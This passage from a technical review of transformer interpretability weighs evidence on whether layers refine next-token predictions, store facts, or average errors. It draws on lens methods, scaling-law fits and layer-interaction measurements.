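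The researchers take the general decline as a sign that attention settles the overall direction early and the feed-forward layers refine it. But some decline is expected anyway, because stopping at layer 3 removes 21 attention updates, while stopping at layer 23 removes one. Removing the same number of consecutive updates at each depth, as Geva and colleagues did at the subject's token, would separate a layer's importance from the number of updates removed.

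## Gradual refinement of the next-token prediction

Iterative inference extends Nishikawa and colleagues' idea of refinement to the whole model. If each layer only improves an early guess at the next word, adding layers can help without filling the residual stream with retrieved facts.

### Why small updates should lower the error

The argument goes back to a study of image classifiers, *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017). It concerns the loss, which for a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right next word. Suppose the stream at some layer is x and the layer adds the update u. If u is small,

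loss(x + u) ≈ loss(x) + gradient · u

The gradient is a vector that gives, for each number in x, how fast the loss rises as that number increases. The loss falls if gradient · u is negative, meaning the update u points at least partly against the gradient.

In the toy model, "cat" and "dog" each have a probability of 50% before the feed-forward layer. If the right word is "dog", the loss is 0.69 and the gradient is (0.5, −0.5). For the feed-forward update u = (1, 2), gradient · u is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the formula gives a new loss of 0.19. The true value is 0.31, because the update is too large for the approximation to be accurate. For an update a tenth of the size, the formula gives a fall of 0.050, close to the true fall of 0.049.

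Repeating this step from the last layer down to the first gives

loss(x(L)) ≈ loss(x(0)) + Σ gradient(l) · u(l)

Here the loss at a middle layer is the loss the model would have if it went straight from that layer to its output step. Training lowers the final loss, so it favours updates that point against the gradient.

Training minimizes only the final loss, so an early layer can raise the loss at its own depth if its update helps a later layer lower it by more. The formula also leaves out terms that matter when updates are large, as they often are in the first layers.

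Jastrzębski and colleagues tested the idea on four ResNets, image classifiers whose layers also add to a running total. They measured the cosine between the gradient and the update from each block, which is roughly equivalent to a transformer layer. The cosine was negative for every block, and more negative for the higher blocks.

Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that early blocks learn new representations while later ones refine them. In two of the networks, the first few blocks made large changes to the image's representation, with updates up to twice as long as the incoming vector, and removing the first block ruined accuracy. Most higher blocks made small changes, and removing any one of them did little harm. The split was weaker in the other two networks, where extra layers between groups of blocks can change the representation instead.

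The last few blocks mostly corrected close calls, images for which a change of less than 10% in probability would change the answer. If these blocks perform steps of an iterative procedure, running one again should help. The researchers ran the last block 20 more times, with its output rescaled. Accuracy on the roughly 51 close calls in the test set rose from 43% to 53%, a gain of only about five images. The loss on the whole test set increased.

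In 2023, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* repeated the gradient test on Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers. At every layer, the update pointed against the gradient at least 95% of the time. The cosines between update and gradient were small, at most 0.05 in magnitude, but each compares vectors of 8.4 million numbers that cover a whole text of 2,048 tokens. Almost all the measured cosines were below −0.0006, compared with only 5% of those between random vectors with the same number of entries.

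This is good evidence that layers in this model tend to lower the loss, but much weaker evidence that they do nothing else. With a cosine of −0.05, only 0.25% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient. The rest has no effect on the loss to first order and could carry other content, such as facts about a subject that aren't needed to predict this text. Each cosine also covers a whole text, so an update could raise the loss at many individual tokens and still count as opposing the gradient.

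### How a lens turns a layer into a prediction

The gradient test shows whether updates help, but not what the model would predict at each layer. For that, researchers use vocabulary projection in one of two forms:

logit lens: scores = W · norm(x(l))

tuned lens: scores = W · norm(A(l) x(l) + b(l))

W contains the output vectors of all the words, and "norm" is the model's final normalisation. The matrix A(l) and the vector b(l) are the tuned lens's correction for layer l. Researchers leave the model itself unchanged and train the correction to minimise

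Σ p(w) ln(p(w) / q(w))

where p is the model's final prediction, q is the lens's prediction, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. This quantity is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two predictions are identical.

Without the correction, the logit lens's average prediction in GPT-Neo-2.7B differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, a small Pythia model and one 75 times its size differed by 0.0068 bits. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and a small OPT model, the logit lens's top prediction was often the word the model had just read.

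Some causal evidence also supports the tuned lens. The researchers looked for directions in layer 18 of Pythia-410M whose removal changed the lens's output, then removed the same directions from the model. Directions with a larger effect on the lens's output also tended to have a larger effect on the model's output (rank correlation of 0.89).

But the tuned lens is trained at every layer to match the model's final prediction, so nothing in its training encourages it to show an intermediate result. If a layer's vector contained no information about the text, the lens could do no better than output the model's average prediction, with very common tokens such as "the" at the top. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, therefore describes the tuned lens as showing what a model is likely to predict rather than what it is computing.

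Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared both lenses with a new one, the Jacobian lens, in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Jacobian lens uses 1,000 texts to estimate how a small change in a layer's vector would, on average, change the model's final vectors at the same token and at later ones. It therefore lists words that the vector makes the model more likely to produce, whether next or later in the text.

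To answer "red" to one prompt, the model first had to identify the subject as Mars. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively higher layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but gave only word fragments in the lower layers. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way up the layers, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks. Across six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the tuned lens was the worst of the three at finding those steps.

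In the bottom third of the model, almost all of the difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens came from b(l), a vector that is the same for every text. The tuned lens's better predictions at those depths therefore came almost entirely from a fixed correction rather than from information specific to the text.

A lens that predicts the output well may also be a poor guide to where to change it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used the logit lens and the tuned lens to predict the layer of Gemma-2-2B where adding a vector would change the answer most. The logit lens led to the best layer, or one nearly as good, for four of five kinds of content, and the tuned lens for only one. For analogies, the tuned lens was off by three layers, and adding the vector there had only 8% of the effect it had at the best layer.

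### Guess, then refine

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence for refinement in language models in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2026, first released in October 2025). They ran GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on Wikipedia passages cut off at random points, and used the tuned lens to record the top predicted word at each layer.

In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top guesses at the first layer, but only about a third of the final predictions. About 80% of the first-layer guesses that were one of these ten tokens had changed by the last layer. When the first guess was a rare word, it changed almost every time. The other three models showed similar patterns. Gupta and colleagues call this "guess-then-refine". They think early layers guess common words because they have too little context to do better, and later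 layers replace these guesses as context builds up.

The pattern may come partly from the tuned lens itself, which defaults to common words whenever a vector contains little information it can use. The logit lens shows the opposite pattern, with words outside the 1,000 most common dominating the early layers. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's well-known failure at those depths, which is plausible, but it means that only the tuned lens supports the finding.

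They offer three reasons to trust the tuned lens. The first is that it gives each word about the same average probability in early layers as the model does at the end. But the lens's training target would produce that match even if the early vectors contained no prediction. They also argue that a bias in the lens would affect every layer, since every layer's lens has the same target. That doesn't follow, because lenses at higher layers have more information and so can rely less on the average.

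Their experiment with a retrained lens is better evidence. They cut the influence of the word "the" on the lens's training by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common guess in the early layers. So its frequency in training can't be the whole explanation. But the other common words kept their full influence, and a correction that favours "a" and "of" may also raise the probability of "the". A more direct test would be to replace each first-layer vector with the average one and count how many guesses stay the same.

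Even the first guesses probably depend partly on the text, though, and not only on a fixed correction. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained tuned lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. At the first layer, the lens's top guess already matched the model's final prediction in roughly 20% to 33% of cases. Always guessing the same word would be unlikely to do so well, so the lens must pick up something from the text even at the first layer of these models. Gupta's 80% and Lombardo's 20% are nearly the same result, because Gupta counts the early guesses that fail and Lombardo counts those that succeed.

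Lombardo and colleagues divide the layers into three phases, based on how much the directions most corrected by the lens change from one layer to the next. On average, candidates for the next word appear in the first fifth of the layers. The word the model will predict becomes the leading candidate over the next three-fifths. In the last fifth, the updates become up to ten times as large, and the logit lens begins to identify that word too. Most of the extra layers in deeper models belong to the middle phase, so the researchers conclude that greater depth mainly helps the model choose between candidates.

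This fits iterative inference, but the study is correlational, and its lens measures each layer by how well the final word can be predicted from it. If a middle layer retrieved the fact that determines the answer, the final word would become more likely than the alternatives in the same way. The large updates at the end are also hard to describe as small corrections.

### Options, answers and function words

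Gupta and colleagues also examined how the use of depth varies with the task. In their first case study, the models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU and did three other tasks with fixed options, such as labelling a text "positive" or "negative". The valid options rose to the top of the lens's ranking in roughly the first half of the layers, and their order kept changing after that. On the multiple-choice questions, Pythia-6.9B favoured option A in the middle layers. On sentiment, it favoured "positive" on average until the last layer.

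They checked this two-step pattern with activation patching, which doesn't depend on the lens. They took the vector at the last token while the model was judging sentiment and copied it into the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with A, B, C or D when they did this in early layers, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in later layers.

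In three of the four models, the switch came at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top. In Llama 3 8B, this ranking appeared later than the switch, partly because words such as "neutral", which wasn't an option, were among the top choices.

The patching shows that the last token's vector comes to determine the type of answer partway through the model. It doesn't show that the model is still choosing between the options at that point, because a vector that already contained the answer "positive" would give the same result. Patching between two multiple-choice questions with different answers would help tell these possibilities apart. If at some layers the copied vector transfers the set of options but not the choice, the model gathers options first and chooses later.

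The second case study followed correct answers to factual questions. When the answer was a single token, it first reached the top of the lens's ranking around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama 3 8B, both of which have 32 layers. When the answer had several tokens, the first one reached the top at about layer 25 in both models, and later tokens did so at earlier layers. For three-token answers in Pythia, the average was about layer 27 for the first token, 20 for the second and 12 for the third.

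Gupta and colleagues take this to mean that starting an answer is harder than continuing it. They are probably right, but continuing an answer may involve little factual recall. After "New York", a model can predict "City" just because the words often occur together. The finding that the first token of a long answer takes more depth than a single-token answer is also less certain, because the difference disappeared when the models answered wrongly.

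The third case study sorted the predicted words by word class. Words such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 in Pythia and Llama 3 8B, while nouns, verbs and adjectives didn't reach it until nearly layer 20. Some of this gap would appear even if the early layers had no information about the text, because a lens that outputs "the" by default is right early whenever the final prediction is "the". The researchers also counted from the last time a word entered the top rank, but this doesn't remove the problem, because a correct default guess can stay there through the later layers.

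Other evidence that harder predictions settle later is mixed. For Pythia-12B, the tuned lens paper compared the layer at which an answer stops changing with the point in training at which the model settled on that answer. Across 11 multiple-choice tasks, answers that took longer to learn tended to settle at higher layers, with rank correlations from 0.16 to 0.66. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) tested whether wrong answers settle later than right ones in five models with roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters. Nearly all the correlations were positive, but 80% were below 0.3. A model that kept refining each prediction until it was good enough should show a larger difference. A transformer passes every token through the same number of layers, so it can't do that, but it could still learn to settle easy cases early.

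### Refinement and retrieval can look the same

"Refinement" suggests that part of the first guess survives. But Gupta and colleagues measure refinement by the share of early guesses that the final layer overturns, so a model whose final layer overturned every early guess would score highest. If the lens shows "the" at layer 1 and "Seattle" at the end, new information has come in, either from other tokens through attention or from the weights, and "Seattle" isn't an improved version of "the".

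A changed top word also does not prove that the underlying change was large. Telling gradual change from sudden change requires comparing the full predictions across layers. The tuned lens paper compared them and found that they tend to converge smoothly, with lower error at each successive layer. This supports gradual refinement better than the count of changed top words does.

But the error can fall smoothly for different reasons. Suppose a model has read "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the right next word is "Seattle". A layer can lower the loss by retrieving "Seattle" from its weights, or by only raising the probability of "Seattle" when it is already the top prediction. Both updates point against the gradient, so the gradient test can't distinguish iterative inference from the accumulation account. It is evidence against only those versions of accumulation in which the added associations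 don't reduce the error.

The accounts may also apply to different depths. In the image networks, new representations came first and refinement later. A similar change seems to occur halfway up Llama 3.1 70B, where layers begin to make smaller updates that strengthen what is already there. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) calls iterative inference and the view that components have specialised roles "non-competing" hypotheses. That seems fair as long as researchers state where each one applies, because otherwise almost any result would fit one or the other.

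### Content for later tokens

A lens applied at the last token shows what the model might predict next. Subject enrichment happens at an earlier token and serves a different purpose. In "Beats Music is owned by", associating Beats Music with Apple at "Music" does little to help predict the next word, "is", but it helps a great deal three tokens later, when the model predicts the word after "by".

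Training rewards both uses, because later tokens can read earlier vectors through attention. For an update u at one token, the first-order change in the loss over the whole text is

change ≈ u · (gradient of this token's loss + gradient of later tokens' losses)

An update that stores "Apple" at "Music" can have no effect on the prediction at "Music" and still help the model predict later tokens. Researchers train the tuned lens to match the prediction at the same token, so nothing in its training would make it show such content.

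Results about depth can seem to disagree partly because studies measure different token positions. In Llama 3.1 8B, Hochman and colleagues found that the subject's vector is usually sufficient for the answer after five or six layers. In the closely related Llama 3 8B, Gupta and colleagues found that a one-token answer becomes the top-ranked prediction at the last token only around layer 20. The studies used different questions, but their results are compatible because the model can process the subject early and bring the result to the last token much later. A late answer at the last token therefore doesn't mean that recall began late.

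Gurnee and colleagues provide more direct evidence that middle layers hold content other than a guess at the next word. They told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence. Partway through the word "crookedly", the Jacobian lens showed "orange" across a range of layers. It showed "edly", the next token, only in the last few layers.

In another experiment, the researchers added the direction for a concept such as "lightning" to the vectors of a user's message. When the model later had to say whether it detected an implanted thought, it named the right concept in most trials, and the change didn't make it say "lightning" earlier in its reply. A vector at one token can therefore hold content that affects only a much later word. Because the researchers added that content themselves, the experiment shows that later layers can use stored content, but it doesn't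 show that feed-forward layers normally supply it.

The Jacobian lens may not work on every model. *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that even the best version of the lens ranked the target words about 100 times lower than the logit lens did. Its apparent successes came from commas, spaces and other filler that scored well whatever the text contained. GPT-2 is far smaller than Sonnet 4.5, which could explain the difference, but the failure calls for caution in applying these results to small models.

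### What would separate the two accounts

One could split the loss gradient at a subject's last token into the part from the next word and the part from later words. If early feed-forward updates at that token mostly lower the loss on later words, they store content. If they mostly lower the loss on the next word, iterative inference describes them better. The published gradient test combines all the tokens of a text, so it can't distinguish these two cases.

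Removing individual neurons would make the same test causal. If the accumulation account is correct, a model without the neurons that promote "Apple" at the token "Music" should still predict "is" as the next word and answer questions about other companies, but it should have more trouble completing "is owned by". Removing neurons that only refine the current prediction should mainly affect the model's prediction of the word right after "Music".

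Another approach is to change the current prediction while keeping the subject the same. If later layers correct errors in the prediction, they should counteract a push towards any wrong word. If they retrieve facts about the subject, they should add much the same content as they would without the push. Self-repair gives some support to error correction, but most of that evidence comes from the last token, where one would expect refinement on either account.

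Finally, an iterative procedure should work with the same layer applied repeatedly. Balef and colleagues tested this on models that predict labels for rows in a table. One layer, run repeatedly, performed about as well as a six-layer model with five times as many parameters. But models of this kind usually learn from artificial tables and base their predictions on the examples in their input, so they don't need stored facts about the world.

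A language model needs to store many facts, and a single repeated layer can store only what fits in its own weights. One could compare a looped language model, which applies one layer repeatedly, with an ordinary model of the same width that has as many layers as the looped model has passes. If depth mainly refines predictions, the two should perform about equally well. If depth mainly gives the model more places to retrieve facts from, the looped model should do worse on factual questions, but the gap should be much smaller on questions whose answers are in the prompt.

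## Whether layers build on one another or average their errors

One way to study what a model gains from extra layers is to compare a looped model with an ordinary one. The main explanations are that later layers build on earlier results (composition), that layers cancel one another's errors (ensemble averaging), and that each layer moves the residual stream a short way along a smooth path (a strict form of iterative inference). In the last case, adding layers makes the steps shorter, so they follow the path more closely. The three explanations differ on how fast the loss should fall with depth and how much the layers should depend on one another.

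### Networks as collections of paths

The idea of averaging comes from image recognition. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied networks whose modules add to a running total, as a transformer's layers do. With an input y0 and two modules, f1 and f2, the output is

y2 = y0 + f1(y0) + f2(y0 + f1(y0))

With two modules, information can reach the output along four paths: through both modules, through either one alone, or through neither. Each additional module doubles the number of paths. Deleting a module closes the half that run through it and leaves the rest open. A network without the running total has only one path, so deleting any layer breaks it.

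Veit and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. When they deleted any one layer from a 15-layer VGG network, an older design without residual connections, its accuracy fell to chance. In a 110-layer residual network with 54 modules, deleting one module usually made no noticeable difference. The error rose smoothly as they deleted or reordered more modules, much as an ensemble's error does when it loses members.

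Most paths run through about half of the modules, but almost all of the gradient in training came through short paths of 5 to 17 modules, which make up only 0.45% of all paths. A network trained with 23 randomly chosen modules active at a time, so that it had only short paths, had an error of 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network.

*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) tests replacing depth with parallel branches. A 14-layer network with ten branches per block misclassified 6.42% of CIFAR-10 images, about the same as two 110-layer networks with the same number of parameters (6.37% and 6.61%). An 8-layer network with 23 branches per block did worse, at 7.37%, so some depth still helped.

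The paths interact, however, unlike the separate members of an ensemble. In the formula above, f2 receives the sum y0 + f1(y0). Because f2 is non-linear, its value for a sum generally differs from the sum of its values for the parts, so one usually can't split the output into four terms, one for each path.

Later in 2016, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber explained the same deletions and reorderings differently in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*. They pointed out that the ensemble view doesn't explain how a layer can keep working when its input changes. They proposed that successive modules estimate the same features and refine them, and that a new level of abstraction begins only where the network changes the size of its representation. In three of the four stages between these changes in a 50-layer image network, each module's features were on average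 about equal to their final values for that stage, and the spread around those values shrank from module to module. Deletion experiments alone therefore can't show whether a network survives deletion because its layers average or because they refine.

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, applied the ensemble reading to attention. They proved that the output of an attention-only network is a sum over paths, each of which passes through at most one head per layer. They argue that such networks rely mostly on short paths, because long ones tend to make all the tokens alike. But each head belongs to many paths, so the members of this ensemble depend on one another. The exact sum also leaves out feed-forward layers, which matter most to the accumulation account. In their experiments, feed-forward layers helped keep the tokens distinct.

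### How far each layer turns the stream

The most direct attempt to choose between the three pictures in language models is *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, which a team from MIT, Harvard and Stanford released in February 2026. They measured the angle between the stream before and after each layer:

angle = arccos(x(l−1)·x(l) / (|x(l−1)| |x(l)|))

For example, a stream that goes from (10, 0) to (10, 5) turns by about 27°.

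The team reasoned that if layers handled successive levels of abstraction, simple inputs should need fewer layers, so some tokens' vectors should stop changing early. In the 24-layer Pythia-410M, this almost never happened. The first and last layers turned the vectors by close to 90°, and the middle layers by much less. The team sorted about 2 million tokens of web text by their pattern of angles. For 99.6% of the tokens, the pattern resembled an even turn of about 26° at every middle layer. The vectors of the remaining 0.4%, mostly the first tokens of documents, nearly stopped changing partway through the layers.

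In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer turned the residual stream by a smaller angle, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. The team takes this as further evidence against composition, because a deeper model that composed more features should repeat the early layers of a shallower one and then add new layers. The linear maps that Csordás and colleagues fitted between a shallow and a deep Qwen model also support this view. Qwen 2.5 and OPT models gave broadly similar angles, although the two groups of tokens were harder to tell apart in OPT.

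But an angle measures the size of a change, not its content. One layer could add a city and the next a sport, and both could turn the stream by 26°. Composition also doesn't require a token's vector to stop changing once the hard part is done, since the remaining layers may prepare the output or store something for later tokens. Curth and colleagues saw some larger models reach answers to easy stories earlier, which could happen without any change in the angles. The result does rule out a strict version of composition, in which layers with nothing to add leave the vector unchanged.

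### Why averaging and smooth steps both predict a power law

To distinguish between the other two pictures, the team used scaling laws, which describe how the loss falls as models grow. Suppose each of L layers estimates the whole change the model must make, and the model averages these estimates. If their errors are independent and have variance v, the error of the average has variance v/L. Near the best possible prediction, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the part of the loss due to limited depth falls as 1/L.

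Suppose instead that the right final state lies at the end of a smooth curve, and each layer covers 1/L of the curve in a straight line. A short straight line misses a curve by an amount proportional to the square of its length, so each layer makes an error of about 1/L². If these errors point in independent directions, L of them add up to about √L × 1/L², or 1/L^1.5. The loss is the square of the total error, so it falls as 1/L³. If all the errors point the same way, they add up to about 1/L and the loss falls as 1/L².

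Both pictures therefore predict a power law, but with different exponents. Doubling the depth should halve this part of the loss under averaging and divide it by eight under smooth steps, or by four if the errors from those steps all point in the same direction.

The team fitted the following formula to results from the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained in many sizes to study scaling:

loss = c₁/m^a + c₂/L^b + c₃/D^d + c₀

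Here m is the width of the stream, L the number of layers and D the number of training tokens. They fitted 203 data points, leaving out the 40 with the highest loss, which didn't follow the same power law. The depth exponent b was 1.2 ± 0.3, or 1.1 ± 0.2 when they didn't count the first and last layers, which seem to do something different from the rest. The first estimate is six standard errors from an exponent of 3 and nearly three from an exponent of 2.

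This is fairly good evidence against smooth steps, if the formula is right. However, depth is hard to separate from width because the wider Chinchilla models are also deeper. The exponent's precision is also unclear, because resampling the 203 points gave an average of 1.01 with a spread of only 0.02, far narrower than the standard error of 0.3.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026), by two of the same researchers, fits similar formulas with the depth exponent fixed at 1. A good fit shows that an exponent of 1 is possible but doesn't test it against other values. For Pythia, Liu and Gore estimated three quantities from six models, and they call their evidence on width and depth less conclusive than that on training time. Their formula also implies that, in a model with the best shape and training budget, limited depth causes only a sixth of the avoidable loss, so the depth exponent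 describes a small part of it. Limited width causes a third and limited training data the other half.

Another difficulty is that a model could reach an exponent of 1 without averaging anything. Suppose each extra layer stores the same number of new associations, starting with the most useful, and the nth most useful one lowers the loss in proportion to 1/n². A model with room for N associations lacks the later ones, which together add about 1/N to its loss. Since N is proportional to the depth L, the loss again falls as 1/L. Liu and Gore acknowledge a large family of theories that trace power laws in the loss to power laws in the data. One argument against this version is that a wider model should also store more, so the loss would depend on width and depth jointly. But the fitted formula assumes that such joint terms are small.

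### Teachers with known paths

The scaling team trained small "student" networks with 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer "teacher", to see what averaging and smooth steps look like when the answer is known. All the networks had feed-forward layers but no attention. In one kind of teacher, every layer had the same weights, so the state followed a smooth path. In the other, each layer had its own random weights, so the path was irregular.

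With wandering teachers, the students' depth exponent was close to 1. As in language models, these students' updates were even, shrank as depth grew, and pointed in directions nearly unrelated to those of neighbouring updates. With smooth teachers, the exponent approached 3 once training had converged.

The team then gave each student block a second feed-forward step that starts from an estimate of the state halfway along, a standard way of following a curve more accurately. This raised the exponent to about 4 for smooth teachers and left it near 1 for wandering ones. The team concludes that the layers of language models probably average their errors, because these models also have an exponent near 1 and weakly related updates.

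An exponent near 1 can also come from unfinished training on a smooth path, which complicates the comparison. When smooth teachers gave nearly all the probability to a few outputs, the exponent was near 1 because the students hadn't finished learning even after 80,000 steps. Language models often make sharply peaked predictions too. The researchers set this case aside because they want to explain the loss that remains after full training.

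The directions of the updates don't show whether layers build on one another or average their errors either. Even with smooth teachers, neighbouring updates in the students pointed in quite different directions. There can also be a systematic relation between updates when the angle between them is close to 90°. In the models where Patrawala and colleagues saw neighbouring layers oppose each other, the average cosine was about −0.2, an angle of 102°. For independent random vectors with 4,096 numbers, even a cosine of −0.1 would be more than six standard deviations from the average.

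Why would layers that a model trains together end up averaging? Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, three of whom worked on the scaling study, looked for the cause in attention. Their small model has to find the two items in its context that are most similar to a query and average their labels. Let A be the average squared error of one layer's answer, and C the average product of two different layers' errors, which is large when the layers make the same mistakes. The squared error of the average of L answers is exactly

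error = C + (A − C)/L

If A is 4 and C is 1, the error is 4 with one layer, 2 with three layers and 1.1 with thirty. Adding layers cancels the mistakes that differ between layers but not the ones they share.

The measured loss fell roughly as 1/L towards a floor on every kind of data the researchers tried. They attribute this to standard attention, which lets each layer pick out the relevant items by itself, so the layers do the same job with different errors. With linear attention, which can't focus as sharply, extra depth stopped helping after one or two layers.

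However, the main version of this model averages by design. Every layer reads the same unchanged context, so the layers can't build on one another, and the model averages their answers. Versions closer to a standard transformer showed similar signs of 1/L scaling, but Peng and colleagues have no clear theory for them and caution that full language models may work differently.

### What layers compute only together

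If layers made separate attempts at the same answer, removing one would leave the others' updates unchanged. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured how far real models depart from this. Let h be the stream as it reaches layer i, and g_i(h) that layer's whole update. If layer j runs next, the stream becomes

h + g_i(h) + g_j(h + g_i(h))

If layer j had ignored what layer i wrote, the result would have been h + g_i(h) + g_j(h). Subtracting one from the other gives

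g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h)

This is the part of layer j's update that depends on layer i having run first. Kim and Lim call it the "connected component" of the two layers.

For example, suppose the stream is a single number h, layer i always adds 1, and layer j adds max(0, h − 1), so it responds only to values above 1. Starting from h = 0.5, layer j alone would add nothing. After layer i raises the stream to 1.5, layer j adds 0.5. The connected component is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so layer j's entire update depends on layer i.

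For three layers, the calculation has to remove everything that single layers and pairs can explain. Write F(12) for the stream after running only layers 1 and 2, and F() for the original stream. Then

U = F(123) − F(12) − F(13) − F(23) + F(1) + F(2) + F(3) − F()

Suppose layers 1 and 2 are the two layers from the example, and layer 3 writes max(0, h − 1.8). The stream ends at 2.0 with only the first two layers and at 2.2 with all three. Layer 3 writes nothing after either layer 1 or layer 2 alone, and U is 0.2, the amount layer 3 writes after both.

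For any set T of layers, the general formula is

U = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) F(S)

where the sum runs over every subset S of T, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of layers in S. Six layers require 64 runs. Kim and Lim divide the length of U by the length of the update that the last layer writes when all the others in the set are present. The ratio isn't a share of that update and can exceed 1.

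They calculated the ratio for sets of two to six neighbouring layers in seven models from the Pythia, OLMo and Amber families, at several points in training. The table shows the ratio for two of the larger models at the first and last points measured.

| Layers in the set | Pythia-6.9B, start | Pythia-6.9B, end | Amber-7B, start | Amber-7B, end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
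| 3 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 1.40 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

The ratio grew in every model and for every set size. The last Pythia measurements come from step 64,000, less than halfway through training. In Pythia-1.4B, the ratios began to rise only after about 2 billion tokens, so the model learns this dependence rather than getting it from the architecture alone.

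The two-layer results are hard to reconcile with layers making separate attempts or taking small steps along a smooth path. On a smooth path, a layer whose input hardly changes should hardly change its update, and the ratio should shrink with each layer added to the set, as it does at the start of training.

The six-layer result is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The six-layer term equals a sum, with alternating signs, of 32 versions of the last layer's update, one for each way of keeping or removing the five layers before it. The last layer receives its normal input in only one version. In the other 31, at least one earlier layer is missing, so the stream may be in a state that never occurs in normal use.

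If each version deviated at random by about a quarter of the update's length, the 32 deviations would add up to 1.4 times that length (√32 × 0.25). Each further layer doubles the number of versions, so the sum would grow by a factor of √2, or 1.41. The ratio in Pythia-6.9B rose by a factor of 1.50 from four to five layers and 1.41 from five to six. So the high value might reflect erratic responses to strange inputs rather than an organised six-step computation. The growth during training could also come partly from earlier layers writing larger updates, which Kim and Lim's ratio doesn't correct for.

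### Deleting the joint part

Kim and Lim next tested whether the connected components affect the model's predictions. They subtracted each one from the stream just after the last layer of its set, let the remaining layers run, and measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. For comparison, they subtracted a random vector of the same length at the same place.

Removing the connected component did more damage than removing a random vector of the same length in all 35 combinations of model and set size. For three layers in Pythia-6.9B, removing the component multiplied perplexity by 809, while removing the random vector doubled it. In Amber-7B, the corresponding factors were 1.8 and 1.05. For six layers in Pythia-6.9B, the factors were 1,253 for the component and 898 for the random vector, so removing almost any vector of that length would have ruined the model.

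A random vector is a weak baseline because most directions in a space of thousands of dimensions have little to do with what the model computes. The connected component is a combination of real layer outputs, so it is much more likely to lie along directions that later layers use. A fairer test would subtract an update that the same layer produces on another text, scaled to the length of the connected component.

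Removing whole blocks of layers gives better evidence that the measure tracks something real. In all 21 combinations of model and block size, removing blocks with larger connected components tended to do more harm, although for pairs of layers in Pythia-1B the correlation was only 0.05. Pythia-410M's perplexity rose from 34.7 to 84 without layers 10 to 12, which had the smallest component of any three neighbouring layers, and to 2,130 without layers 5 to 7, which had the largest.

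### Averaging within groups of layers

The scaling study's depth exponent describes how the average loss changes from one model to another, while the connected components in Kim and Lim's study describe how the layers of one model respond to one another. The two findings can therefore both be true, even though they seem to contradict each other.

A model could show both results. Suppose it has to identify a subject and then recall a fact about it, with half of its L layers working on each step. If the layers in each half average their errors, the error at each step has variance 2v/L. The loss still falls as 1/L, even though the second half depends entirely on the first.

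The scaling team rejects the idea that each added layer handles a new level of abstraction, but accepts that layers may form groups with different functions, and that a deeper model has larger groups rather than more of them. To illustrate, they repeated the causal tracing of the Space Needle prompt on Pythia-12B. Restoring vectors in either of two regions brought back "Seattle", one in lower layers at the tokens of "Space Needle" and the other in higher layers at "downtown".

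The probability fluctuated from layer to layer within each region, which was interpreted as a sign that many layers store similar information. The experiment is not enough to support that conclusion, because a restored vector contains everything that lower layers have added. Restoring it at many layers could therefore bring back the answer even if only one layer had supplied the fact.

Average loss can also miss rare composition. If 1% of tokens need a further step of computation and extra layers halve the loss on those tokens, the average over all tokens hardly changes. The small angles in the middle layers don't rule out composition either, because one small update can depend completely on another. In the one-number example, suppose the stream starts at 0.95 and layer i adds only 0.1. Layer j then adds 0.05, but it would have added nothing without layer i.

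However, a layer can depend on an earlier layer's update without composing with it. If layer i adds 1 to the stream and layer j always removes half of whatever is there, the connected component is −0.5, although layer j has computed nothing new. Patrawala and colleagues found something like this in Llama 3.1 8B. They took pairs of neighbouring layers with opposing updates and split the first layer's update into directions. The second layer cancelled some of the strongest components almost completely and strengthened others by about half.

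They suggest that a layer adds several candidate features and the next one, using more context, removes those that don't fit. In the number 1,808,202, a layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million" at the token "202", and the next layer might keep only "million". They didn't test this explanation directly. But numbers, dates and punctuation, which depend heavily on context, showed more corrections than words such as "sustainability", and corrections became more frequent later in a text. Like Kim and Lim's ratios, the opposition develops during training. It was absent from OLMo 7B after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%.

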